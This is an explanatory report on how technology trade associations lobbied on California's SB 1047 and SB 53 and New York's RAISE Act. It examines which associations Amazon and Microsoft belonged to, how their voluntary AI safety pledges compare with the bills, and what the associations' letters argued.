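# Trade associations as a lobbying channel for cloud companies on US state frontier AI bills

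## The companies, their safety pledges and the three bills

A trade association is an organisation that companies fund to represent their industry to government. Between 2024 and 2026, several technology and business associations opposed or tried to narrow three state bills on the most capable artificial intelligence models: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in New York. The associations' members include hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at very large scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Indirect lobbying is when a company influences legislation through a body it funds or belongs to rather than in its own name.

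Amazon and Microsoft had also made safety pledges, which are voluntary public commitments on how a company will test and secure its models, with no legal penalty for breach. The bills would have made parts of those pledges binding under state law, with penalties for violations. This raises the suspicion that a trade association lets a company keep its promises in public while indirectly opposing the rules that would enforce them.

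### Frontier models and the two interests of a cloud company

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. California law defines it as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Foundation models learn from broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. The total number of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so an older model can become a frontier model if its developer keeps training it.

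SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill doesn't name any companies, but Amazon and Microsoft each have many times that revenue. Whether the heavier duties apply to them depends on how much computing power they use to train their own models.

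Amazon and Microsoft both develop models. When the White House drew up its list of promises in 2023, it used Titan, Amazon's model at the time, as one marker of the industry frontier, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. But Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing power to other developers for training models, and a law on frontier models can affect that business too.

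SB 1047 explicitly covered both developers and, as Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), "those providing the computing power to train such models". According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), anyone operating a large computing cluster, such as a cloud company, would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, including an assessment of whether a prospective customer intended to train one.

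SB 53 has no such clause. A company that only rents out machines is not a frontier developer under its definitions, and the law firm Cooley reads New York's Act, too, as aimed primarily at developers. The seller is left with an indirect interest in its customers' costs, and perhaps in CalCompute, a public computing cluster that both California bills proposed. A publicly owned cloud could in principle compete with private ones, but the bills only provided for a consortium to plan it, and only if funding became available.

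### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

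The document itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

- to red-team models, that is, to have insiders and outside experts attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication;
- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft and insiders;
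- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests;
- to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. Read literally, these promises did not bind a company whose next model was less powerful than the best one available. When the second group signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

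The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. In its own preamble, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Amazon and Microsoft therefore agreed to a text that anticipated law, but they did not promise to support any particular bill.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further on severe risks. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate took up SB 1047 on the floor. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Amazon and Microsoft among the 16 original signatories, along with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and non-US companies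 such as Mistral AI, Naver and Zhipu.ai. More organisations joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it identifies and limits severe risks from its frontier models, by the next summit, in France. In it, the company was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and state what would happen if a model reached one. In the extreme case, a signatory would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise is strongly worded, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other "trusted actors", and may let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

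Neither set of commitments carries a penalty, though under federal consumer law the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did under the earlier set. They scored each of the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of those commitments, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft met 73.3 per cent of the indicators and Amazon 66.7 per cent, against an average of about 53 per cent.

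Those figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero on that point. A single visible step can also earn a company the mark, even if it acts differently elsewhere. Still, the figures suggest that Amazon and Microsoft took the White House pledge more seriously than most signatories, or at least documented it better. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded, but Microsoft declined to comment when FedScoop asked the signatories whether they planned to stick to them.

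The pledges and the bills overlap a good deal on safety frameworks. The California legislature wrote into SB 53 a finding that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. For a company that had signed at Seoul, much of what SB 53 added was therefore a fixed set of topics, a regulator and a fine. Neither pledge contains anything corresponding to SB 1047's duty to screen cloud customers, so Amazon or Microsoft could have fought that clause without breaking either pledge.

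### The three bills in brief

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model and to build in a way to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their actual use. But he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he convened a working group to study the matter.

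SB 53, also Wiener's, was the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill for its 11 September hearing in *SB 53* (2025), which describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

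New York's RAISE Act, by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was originally closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on the condition that the legislature rewrite the Act. The new version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and the audit and follows SB 53 in most respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

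### Where outside groups can act on a bill

In both states, a bill goes through committees, then to a vote in each chamber, then to the governor. Outside groups can try to influence every stage, but the main bargaining can happen at different stages in the two states.

The history of SB 53 in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows how a bill moves through California's legislature. The bill went to two Senate policy committees and then to the Appropriations Committee, which weighs the cost to the state and kept the bill on a holding list, the "suspense file", for a month. The full Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly then repeated the process with its own committees and sent the bill back for the Senate to agree to its changes.

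An association puts its position on the record at committee hearings. It can support a bill, oppose it, or register as "oppose unless amended", meaning it opposes the bill but names the changes that would end its opposition. Committee staff then list these positions in a written analysis for the members. These records can lag behind the bill's text. In the September analysis of SB 53, staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments printed late the previous week.

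Most of this activity is aimed at amending bills. Legislators amended SB 53 seven times in seven months, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between early June and late August 2024 alone. Votes are a poor guide to how much pressure a bill is under. No committee recorded more than one vote against SB 53, yet the Assembly committee's analysis lists a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed it since July "to address opposition concerns". The analysis is good evidence that opposition mattered, but it does not attribute particular changes to particular groups, so it is weak evidence of whose opposition it was.

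Once both chambers have agreed on a text, California's governor can no longer bargain over the wording, but an association can still send him a veto request, a letter asking him to reject the bill. It has little time to do so. Newsom had SB 1047 on his desk for 20 days and SB 53 for six. After a veto, the legislature has 60 calendar days, not counting joint recess, to consider an override, under the rule printed in a daily file of the California State Assembly (2024), but it did not override the veto of SB 1047.

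New York gives its governor far more time. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that she has ten days to act on a bill while the legislature is in session and 30 days when it is not. That period starts only when she asks for the bill and receives it. If she doesn't act by the end of the year, the bill dies by "pocket veto". Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but it did not formally reach Hochul until December, so associations had half a year to lobby a single office.

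Governor Hochul could also negotiate changes to the bill before signing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes these chapter amendments, which a governor negotiates with legislative leaders and the sponsor as a condition of signing, and which the legislature then passes as a separate law. In her approval message, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, judged that the amendments she insisted on had "dampened considerably" the reach of the bill. A group that wants a weaker bill can therefore lose the last floor vote in New York and still get much of what it wants, whereas in California it has to win changes before that vote.

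### Timeline

The minor dates below come from trackers and reference sites. The start date of SB 1047 is from Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the start date of the RAISE Act is from Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the date New York's amendments passed is from the AI Law Wiki.

| Date | Bill | Step |
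|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | The Senate takes it up on the floor and sends it to the Assembly |
| 28–29 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Final floor sessions in the Assembly and the Senate |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 5 March 2025 | RAISE Act | Introduction in New York |
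| 28 May 2025 | SB 53 | The Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 12 June 2025 | RAISE Act | Both houses pass it |
| 12 September 2025 | SB 53 | The Assembly passes it, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | SB 53 | The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs it on condition of chapter amendments |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | The law takes effect |
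| 8 January 2026 | RAISE Act | Gounardes introduces the amending bill |
| 28 January 2026 | RAISE Act | The Senate passes the amendments, 58–1 |
| 11 March 2026 | RAISE Act | The Assembly passes the amendments |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the amended version |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | The amended law takes effect |

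## Who belongs to the associations and who decides what they say

Trade associations sign letters to legislators in their own names, so a letter against a bill does not by itself show what Amazon or Microsoft wanted. It helps to know whether each company belonged to the association that year and how much members control what its staff write. Companies and associations disclose a fair amount about membership but much less about control.

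### What counts as a trade association

Most American trade associations are 501(c)(6) organisations, named after the section of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts them from income tax. Their members pay dues, and their staff lobby, go to court and publish studies.

A think tank publishes research and policy proposals. It is usually a charity funded by donations and has no members to represent. A super PAC collects unlimited donations to spend on elections, but it is not allowed to give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A single-issue campaign tries to pass or stop one measure, and its backers may not agree on any other issue.

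Trade associations can run ordinary political action committees (PACs), which give to candidates. Amazon reports in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) that it gave $50,000 to the California PAC of TechNet, a technology association, and $20,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce's PAC. Microsoft is more restrictive, writing in its policy on political participation that since July 2010 it has told its associations not to use its money for independent election spending.

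Amazon also publishes a list of organisations that received $10,000 or more from its public policy office. It describes many of them as engaging in "indirect lobbying" on its behalf, but the list includes universities, consumer groups, and think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Cato Institute. A payment is therefore good evidence of a link to Amazon, but it proves membership only if the recipient is a membership body.

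### The associations

TechNet is a network of technology chief executives and senior executives that says it has over 100 member companies, from start-ups to global firms. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members in January 2022. It also reports that TechNet had offices in Sacramento and Albany by 2021.

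OpenAI and Anthropic joined TechNet later. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists both before a group of five that included Cohere, another model developer. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates that group to 1 October 2024, two days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The order of the announcements doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were already members while SB 1047 was going through the legislature. Axios explained that as companies grow and become involved in issues before Congress, they want a group like TechNet to support them and fight off bills they dislike.

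The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was founded in 1972 and represents communications and technology companies. It lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and runs separate centres for litigation and state policy. Its January 2021 member list, in an archived copy of its site, included Amazon, Facebook and Google. In earlier decades, CCIA was active in antitrust cases involving IBM, AT&T and Microsoft. In October 2023, it joined NetChoice and Chamber of Progress in filing *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), which supported Amazon against the Federal Trade Commission.

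Chamber of Progress is younger and has a clearer political identity. It started in 2021 as what Morning Consult called a left-leaning trade association, aimed at Democratic lawmakers when many progressives wanted to break up the big technology companies. The Washington Times (2021) reported that its founder, Adam Kovacevich, had led Google's US public policy team. Amazon, Facebook and Google were among the founding companies, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023). The group calls its funders "corporate partners" rather than members. In a letter to a California Senate committee opposing SB 1047, Chamber of Progress (2024) described itself as "a tech industry association" and did not name any of its partners.

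The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other businesses. In a letter of 21 August 2025 opposing SB 53, it listed 40 members in a footnote, including Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Cohere (Business Software Alliance, 2025). Amazon, Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the list. A legislator could tell from the footnote whose industry the letter represented, which was not possible with the Chamber of Progress letter.

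Five other groups come up less often or have a much broader remit:

- NetChoice represents online businesses and campaigns for free enterprise and free expression on the internet. It named Meta, YouTube and Etsy among its members in the 2023 brief.
- The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) covers software and information companies.
- Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York. It urged Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and its members include Google and Meta, according to the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025).
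- The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers across the state's economy.
- The US Chamber of Commerce, a separate organisation, is the largest business federation in the country.

### Who belonged in 2025

The table below covers 2025, the year of the letters on SB 53 and the veto requests on the RAISE Act. "Yes" and "no" are based on evidence from that year. For Amazon, "yes" means that the association is on the company's list of payments for 2025. A question mark means that membership in 2025 is unconfirmed, with the nearest evidence, if any, in brackets. "FY" means Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends on 30 June.

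| Association | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Yes | ? (not on its FY24 list) | Yes | ? (member in 2022) | ? (joined by October 2024) | ? (joined by October 2024) |
| CCIA | Yes | ? (on its FY14 list, not FY24) | ? (member in 2021, on the board in 2026) | ? (member in 2021) | ? | ? |
| Chamber of Progress | Yes | ? (not on its FY24 list) | ? (founding company, 2021) | ? (founding company, 2021) | ? | ? |
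| BSA | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| NetChoice | Yes | ? (not on its FY24 list) | ? (YouTube a member in 2023) | ? (member in 2023) | ? | ? |
| SIIA | Yes | ? (not on its FY24 list) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Tech:NYC | Yes | ? (on its FY24 list) | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| CalChamber | Yes | ? (on its FY21 list, not FY24) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| US Chamber | Yes | ? (on its FY24 list) | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Google is marked "yes" for TechNet because it had a seat on the association's Executive Council in April 2025. The BSA entries come from the August letter, which introduces its list with the word "include". The list may therefore be incomplete, so a "no" is slightly less certain than a "yes". Amazon's "no" is more certain than the others because Amazon's own list also omits BSA.

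The evidence of membership is weaker for 2024, the year of SB 1047. Amazon belonged to TechNet in 2022 and 2025 and to CCIA in 2021 and 2025, so it very probably belonged to both in 2024. Microsoft's list covers only the first half of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were in TechNet by October 2024, but the main fight over the bill came earlier, and this doesn't show that they were members then.

### Amazon and Microsoft in different associations

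For its 2024 fiscal year, Microsoft listed 20 trade associations and gave a range for what it paid each. The US Chamber received the most, between $500,000 and $999,999. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a national technology association, was in the next range, which starts at $100,000. Tech:NYC received between $25,000 and $99,000.

Fifteen of those 20 also appear on Amazon's list for 2025. Several are local, such as the Bellevue Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Roundtable, as one would expect with both companies based near Seattle. Others, notably the Data Center Coalition, reflect shared business interests. So the two companies do much of their indirect lobbying through the same organisations.

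Amazon and Microsoft overlap much less among the nine associations in the table. Amazon paid eight of them in 2025, all except BSA. Microsoft can be linked to three in or near the period of the bills: BSA, Tech:NYC and the US Chamber. The other six (TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, SIIA and CalChamber) are missing from Microsoft's latest list.

Amazon also holds senior positions in two of its associations. In April 2025, TechNet's Executive Council included David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, but nobody from Microsoft. Under Amazon's political engagement policy, the officer in Zapolsky's post oversees its public policy teams and takes part in the annual review of its lobbying expenses, including payments to associations. In September 2026, CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* listed an Amazon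 executive as vice chairman, and Google and Apple also had seats on the board.

The omission of TechNet from Microsoft's 2024 list is weaker evidence about membership than Amazon's presence on a list. Microsoft's list also omits BSA, which named Microsoft as a member about fourteen months after the period covered by the list ended. Microsoft may have left BSA and rejoined, but the list could also be incomplete. It covers only dues paid by one department, Corporate, External and Legal Affairs, and its lowest range starts at $25,000, so it could miss a TechNet membership paid for with a smaller amount or from another budget.

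Membership and payments also change over time. In its 2014 fiscal year, Microsoft paid BSA more than $1 million and CCIA between $100,000 and $499,999. By 2018, its payment to BSA had fallen to between $100,000 and $499,999. Microsoft's list included CalChamber in 2021 but not in 2024. An old member list can therefore wrongly link a company to a letter that the association wrote after the company left. In June 2026, the newest list on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page was still the one for 2024, so the company had published nothing comparable for the period of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

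"The cloud companies' associations" is too broad a label for these bills. A letter from TechNet or CCIA may partly reflect Amazon's interests, but this evidence suggests it is a poor guide to Microsoft's. A letter from BSA is relevant to Microsoft and OpenAI, but not to Amazon.

### How associations arrive at a position

Practice varies, but in a typical trade association the staff follow hundreds of bills, pick those that matter to members, and draft a position. Lobbyists from the member companies then comment on the draft, often in a policy committee, and a board sets general priorities and settles the most sensitive disputes. State legislatures move quickly, so staff handle much of the detail. CCIA employs state policy managers for particular regions, including the West, according to its *Team* page. A policy director on BSA's staff signed its letter on SB 53, and Chamber of Progress's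 senior director for technology policy signed its letter on SB 1047. The signatures don't show which companies, if any, saw the drafts.

Association staff have reason to avoid offending a company that pays a large share of the budget, so associations tend to take positions that no large member rejects. These are usually broad objections, such as that a definition is vague or that Congress should act instead of the states, rather than positions that would help one member at another's expense. If a letter came about this way, it is evidence that no major member objected strongly enough to stop it, but not that every member wanted it or that any particular company asked for it.

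Dues give some idea of which members matter most, but the disclosures are hard to compare. Microsoft publishes ranges for its dues and the part of its payments that associations spent on lobbying and other non-deductible political activity. For 2024 that part was $283,500 at the US Chamber, $81,375 at ITI and $3,600 at Tech:NYC. Amazon publishes names without amounts. According to a shareholder proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, Amazon's list for 2022 named 588 recipients but did not show how much of the money went to lobbying. Chamber of Progress does not disclose what its partners give, so outsiders can't tell how much of its budget comes from Amazon.

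Large members do not always get the policy positions they want. The US Chamber has an 84-member board and a 14-person executive committee, and Microsoft has a seat on the board. E&E News' *Climate strife divides US Chamber. Will departures follow?* found that ten companies on the board had reported some disagreement with the Chamber over climate policy. Two of them, Shell and Ford, also sat on the executive committee. Pfizer said it had tried to influence the Chamber's climate position without success. The Chamber told E&E News that it was following the wishes of its corporate donors, and that may well be true for most of them.

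This is good evidence that a company can sit on a board, pay dues and still disagree with what the association does. It applies only partly to the technology groups. The US Chamber has to balance the interests of oil producers, carmakers and software firms, and one company is a small part of its board. TechNet's Executive Council had nine members in April 2025, two of them from Amazon and Google. TechNet would probably find a strong objection from either company harder to ignore than the Chamber would. But a seat on the council doesn't show that a company approved a particular letter.

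Chamber of Progress denies that its funders have any formal control. In a notice at the end of *Tech agrees to internal and external testing prior to releasing AI systems*, it says its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". It adds that it does not speak for individual companies and keeps to its principles even when partners disagree. It repeated this in February 2026, in response to a report on technology lobbying in Europe (Chamber of Progress, 2026).

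There is no particular reason to doubt that the statement describes the group's rules accurately. If so, Chamber of Progress's positions are weaker evidence of what its members want than those of an association whose members approve its letters. But a company can have influence without a vote. In May 2021 Politico obtained emails in which a Google public affairs employee asked colleagues to help fill a vacancy at Chamber of Progress and mentioned regular contact with the group. The 2023 brief supporting Amazon, one of the group's funders, also suggests close ties. Neither shows that a company dictated a position, and staff who already share the industry's outlook may not need instructions.

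Companies can also stop paying. Microsoft reviews its memberships every year and warns that belonging to a group "does not and should not imply" that it endorses all the group's positions. But the same policy rules out supporting groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against Microsoft's business interests and policy agenda. Amazon also writes that it may not agree with every position of the organisations it funds, but expects its support to advance policies "aligned with our interests". An association could probably disagree with either company over one bill without losing its funding, but it would risk losing the money if it opposed the company consistently.

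## SB 1047: outright opposition

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies opposed SB 1047 from its first committee hearing until it reached the governor's desk. Their letters never took the position "oppose unless amended", although Senator Scott Wiener rewrote much of the bill during that period. Some of their objections were accurate when they made them, but others described wording that he had already changed.

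### What the bill required

Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024) on 7 February 2024. The introduced version was built around a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made any of these harms much easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes autonomously, or threats of similar severity.

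A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury. One that couldn't had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and gave every developer of a covered model the same duties. They had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The list of critical harms stayed roughly the same.

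| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 computing operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, plus some costly adaptations of such models |
| Safety protocol | Only for models without a positive safety determination | For every covered model, with a redacted copy for the public |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the developer's custody, control or possession | Training, plus models and derivatives under the developer's control |
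| Ban on training | If an unreasonable risk remained | None |
| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk remained | If there was an unreasonable risk |
| Audits | Third-party audits "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Compliance statements | Perjury for a false safety determination | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10 per cent of development cost, excluding labour, then 30 per cent | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
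| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models |

By definition, a newly trained covered model cost more than $100 million in computing, so the maximum penalty for a first violation, which was based on that cost, was at least about $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. But a developer that skipped its audit without harming or endangering anyone did not face the computing-based penalty.

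Some of the amendments were unfavourable to the industry. In June 2024 an Assembly committee proposed compulsory outside audits from 2028, and the final text brought the date forward to 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had asked in spring 2024 for independent audits.

### The duty on cloud companies

The February text excluded computing clusters from its definition of "developer" and gave their operators separate duties. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, linked by a very fast network, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs don't reach theoretical capacity, but the definition was clearly aimed at data centres that could train a covered model within weeks or months.

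Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three companies controlling access to cloud computing power and large models. Its statement appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing of 2 April.

For any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, the final text required an operator to:

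- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

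This applied to a cloud company even if it had never trained a model of its own. The penalty was up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Unlike the percentage penalty for developers, it did not depend on any harm or threat.

These sums are small for a hyperscaler. The February text set no separate penalties for operators, and its only civil penalty was a share of the cost of developing the covered model, which could have been far more. By August, the penalties probably concerned cloud companies less than the requirements to judge what their customers intended and to be able to cut them off.

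The bill also originally required operators to publish a uniform price schedule for access to their clusters. Wiener wanted start-ups to have the same opportunities as larger companies. The rule could have disrupted the cloud business more than the identity checks would, because big customers often negotiate their own prices. The rule was still in the bill in June but not in the final text.

Yet none of the letters discussed below objected to the price rule. Someone may have opposed it in meetings, or legislators may have dropped it for their own reasons. Either way, the letters do not fully show what the cloud companies or their associations wanted from the bill.

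### The letters and who signed them

CalChamber coordinated the largest coalition, and its policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed on behalf of the other groups. CCIA and TechNet joined its letters to both Senate committees and its request for a veto. Two other national groups, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote separately.

| Date in 2024 | Addressed to | From |
|---|---|---|
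| 11 March | Senate Judiciary Committee | Chamber of Progress |
| 26 March | Senate Judiciary Committee | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, SIIA, Association of National Advertisers, California Manufacturers and Technology Association, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association |
| 8 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | The same eight, plus Silicon Valley Leadership Group and California Land Title Association |
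| 22 August | Governor Newsom | US Chamber of Commerce |
| 23 August | Legislators, before the floor votes | CalChamber and allied organisations |
| 28 August | Governor Newsom | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, R Street Institute, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechFreedom |
| 6 September | Governor Newsom | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and 11 others |

The September letter added the National Venture Capital Association, local chambers of commerce in Los Angeles and San Diego, two regional technology groups and an association of women business owners. SIIA and the manufacturers were no longer on the list, though that doesn't show that either had changed its position.

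The coalition's members include land title companies and market researchers, which have no obvious stake in who rents a supercomputer. Because its membership is so varied, its letters are hard to attribute to any one company.

In March the coalition went through the bill's definitions clause by clause. In May it said that one recent amendment merely changed terminology, that some of the others made the bill worse, and that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars. By 23 August it had given up on amendments, writing in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a short appeal to legislators before they voted, that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

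The California Chamber of Commerce's veto request (2024) was a little more conciliatory. The signatories said they would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on federal safety standards. They sent the request three days before Newsom formally received the bill on 9 September (LegiScan).

The two groups that wrote separately focused on other objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that it would discourage small businesses from using open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and modify (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). In March, Chamber of Progress accused Wiener of making developers guard against imaginary disasters and of favouring established models over new ones.

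Neither group mentioned the checks on cloud customers. Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and in August it and its co-signatories complained that legislators had reduced the project to a feasibility study. A group acting only on behalf of Amazon's cloud business would be unlikely to ask for a public competitor.

The CalChamber coalition objected to the customer checks in all four of its documents. That objection fits the interests of Amazon, which very probably belonged to both CCIA and TechNet in 2024. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft, whose clearest link that year was to the US Chamber.

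### Safety before training

In March, the coalition mainly argued that the bill barred developers from training a model until they had certified it was safe, even though they had to train it to find out. Chamber of Progress likewise called a positive determination before training "effectively impossible".

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee answered that this misread the text. Before training, a developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. If it couldn't, it could still train the model with the required safeguards in place, and the staff expected most developers to do so.

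The staff were right about the supposed trap, but they understated how strict the bill was. One safeguard barred developers from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Developers therefore had to judge a model's risks before training it, and that judgement could stop them from going ahead, though they did not have to prove the model safe in advance.

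An amendment of 30 April turned the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". In its letter of 8 May, the coalition dropped its claim that developers were trapped and complained instead that the exemption had much the same definition as the determination, which was largely true.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. Its proposals are in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for the hearing of 18 June. The final text did not ban training. It still required a protocol, security measures and a shutdown capability before training began, but a developer could assess the finished model before releasing it. The coalition listed the timing of training among the concerns that amendments had "touched on".

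### Liability and fault

As the argument about training weakened, the coalition focused more on liability. In its veto request, it told Newsom that SB 1047 imposed liability "regardless of culpability". It compared developers to engine designers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine and were "automatically liable" if somebody did.

This was a poor description of the final bill. Automatic liability would mean that a developer paid for harm even if it had done nothing wrong. SB 1047 asked for reasonable care, and it listed what a court should consider:

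- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- whether the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The bill also excluded harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a model, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill added specific precautions and let the Attorney General enforce them.

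The coalition also asked whether going ahead could ever be "reasonable" if a developer could not rule out misuse by a third party. Reasonable care does not normally mean eliminating every risk, and the bill prohibited only unreasonable ones. But courts would have had to work out much of what the terms meant, and developers would have had little guidance until the first cases. In April the Judiciary staff had also warned that "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions that the bill was hard to interpret.

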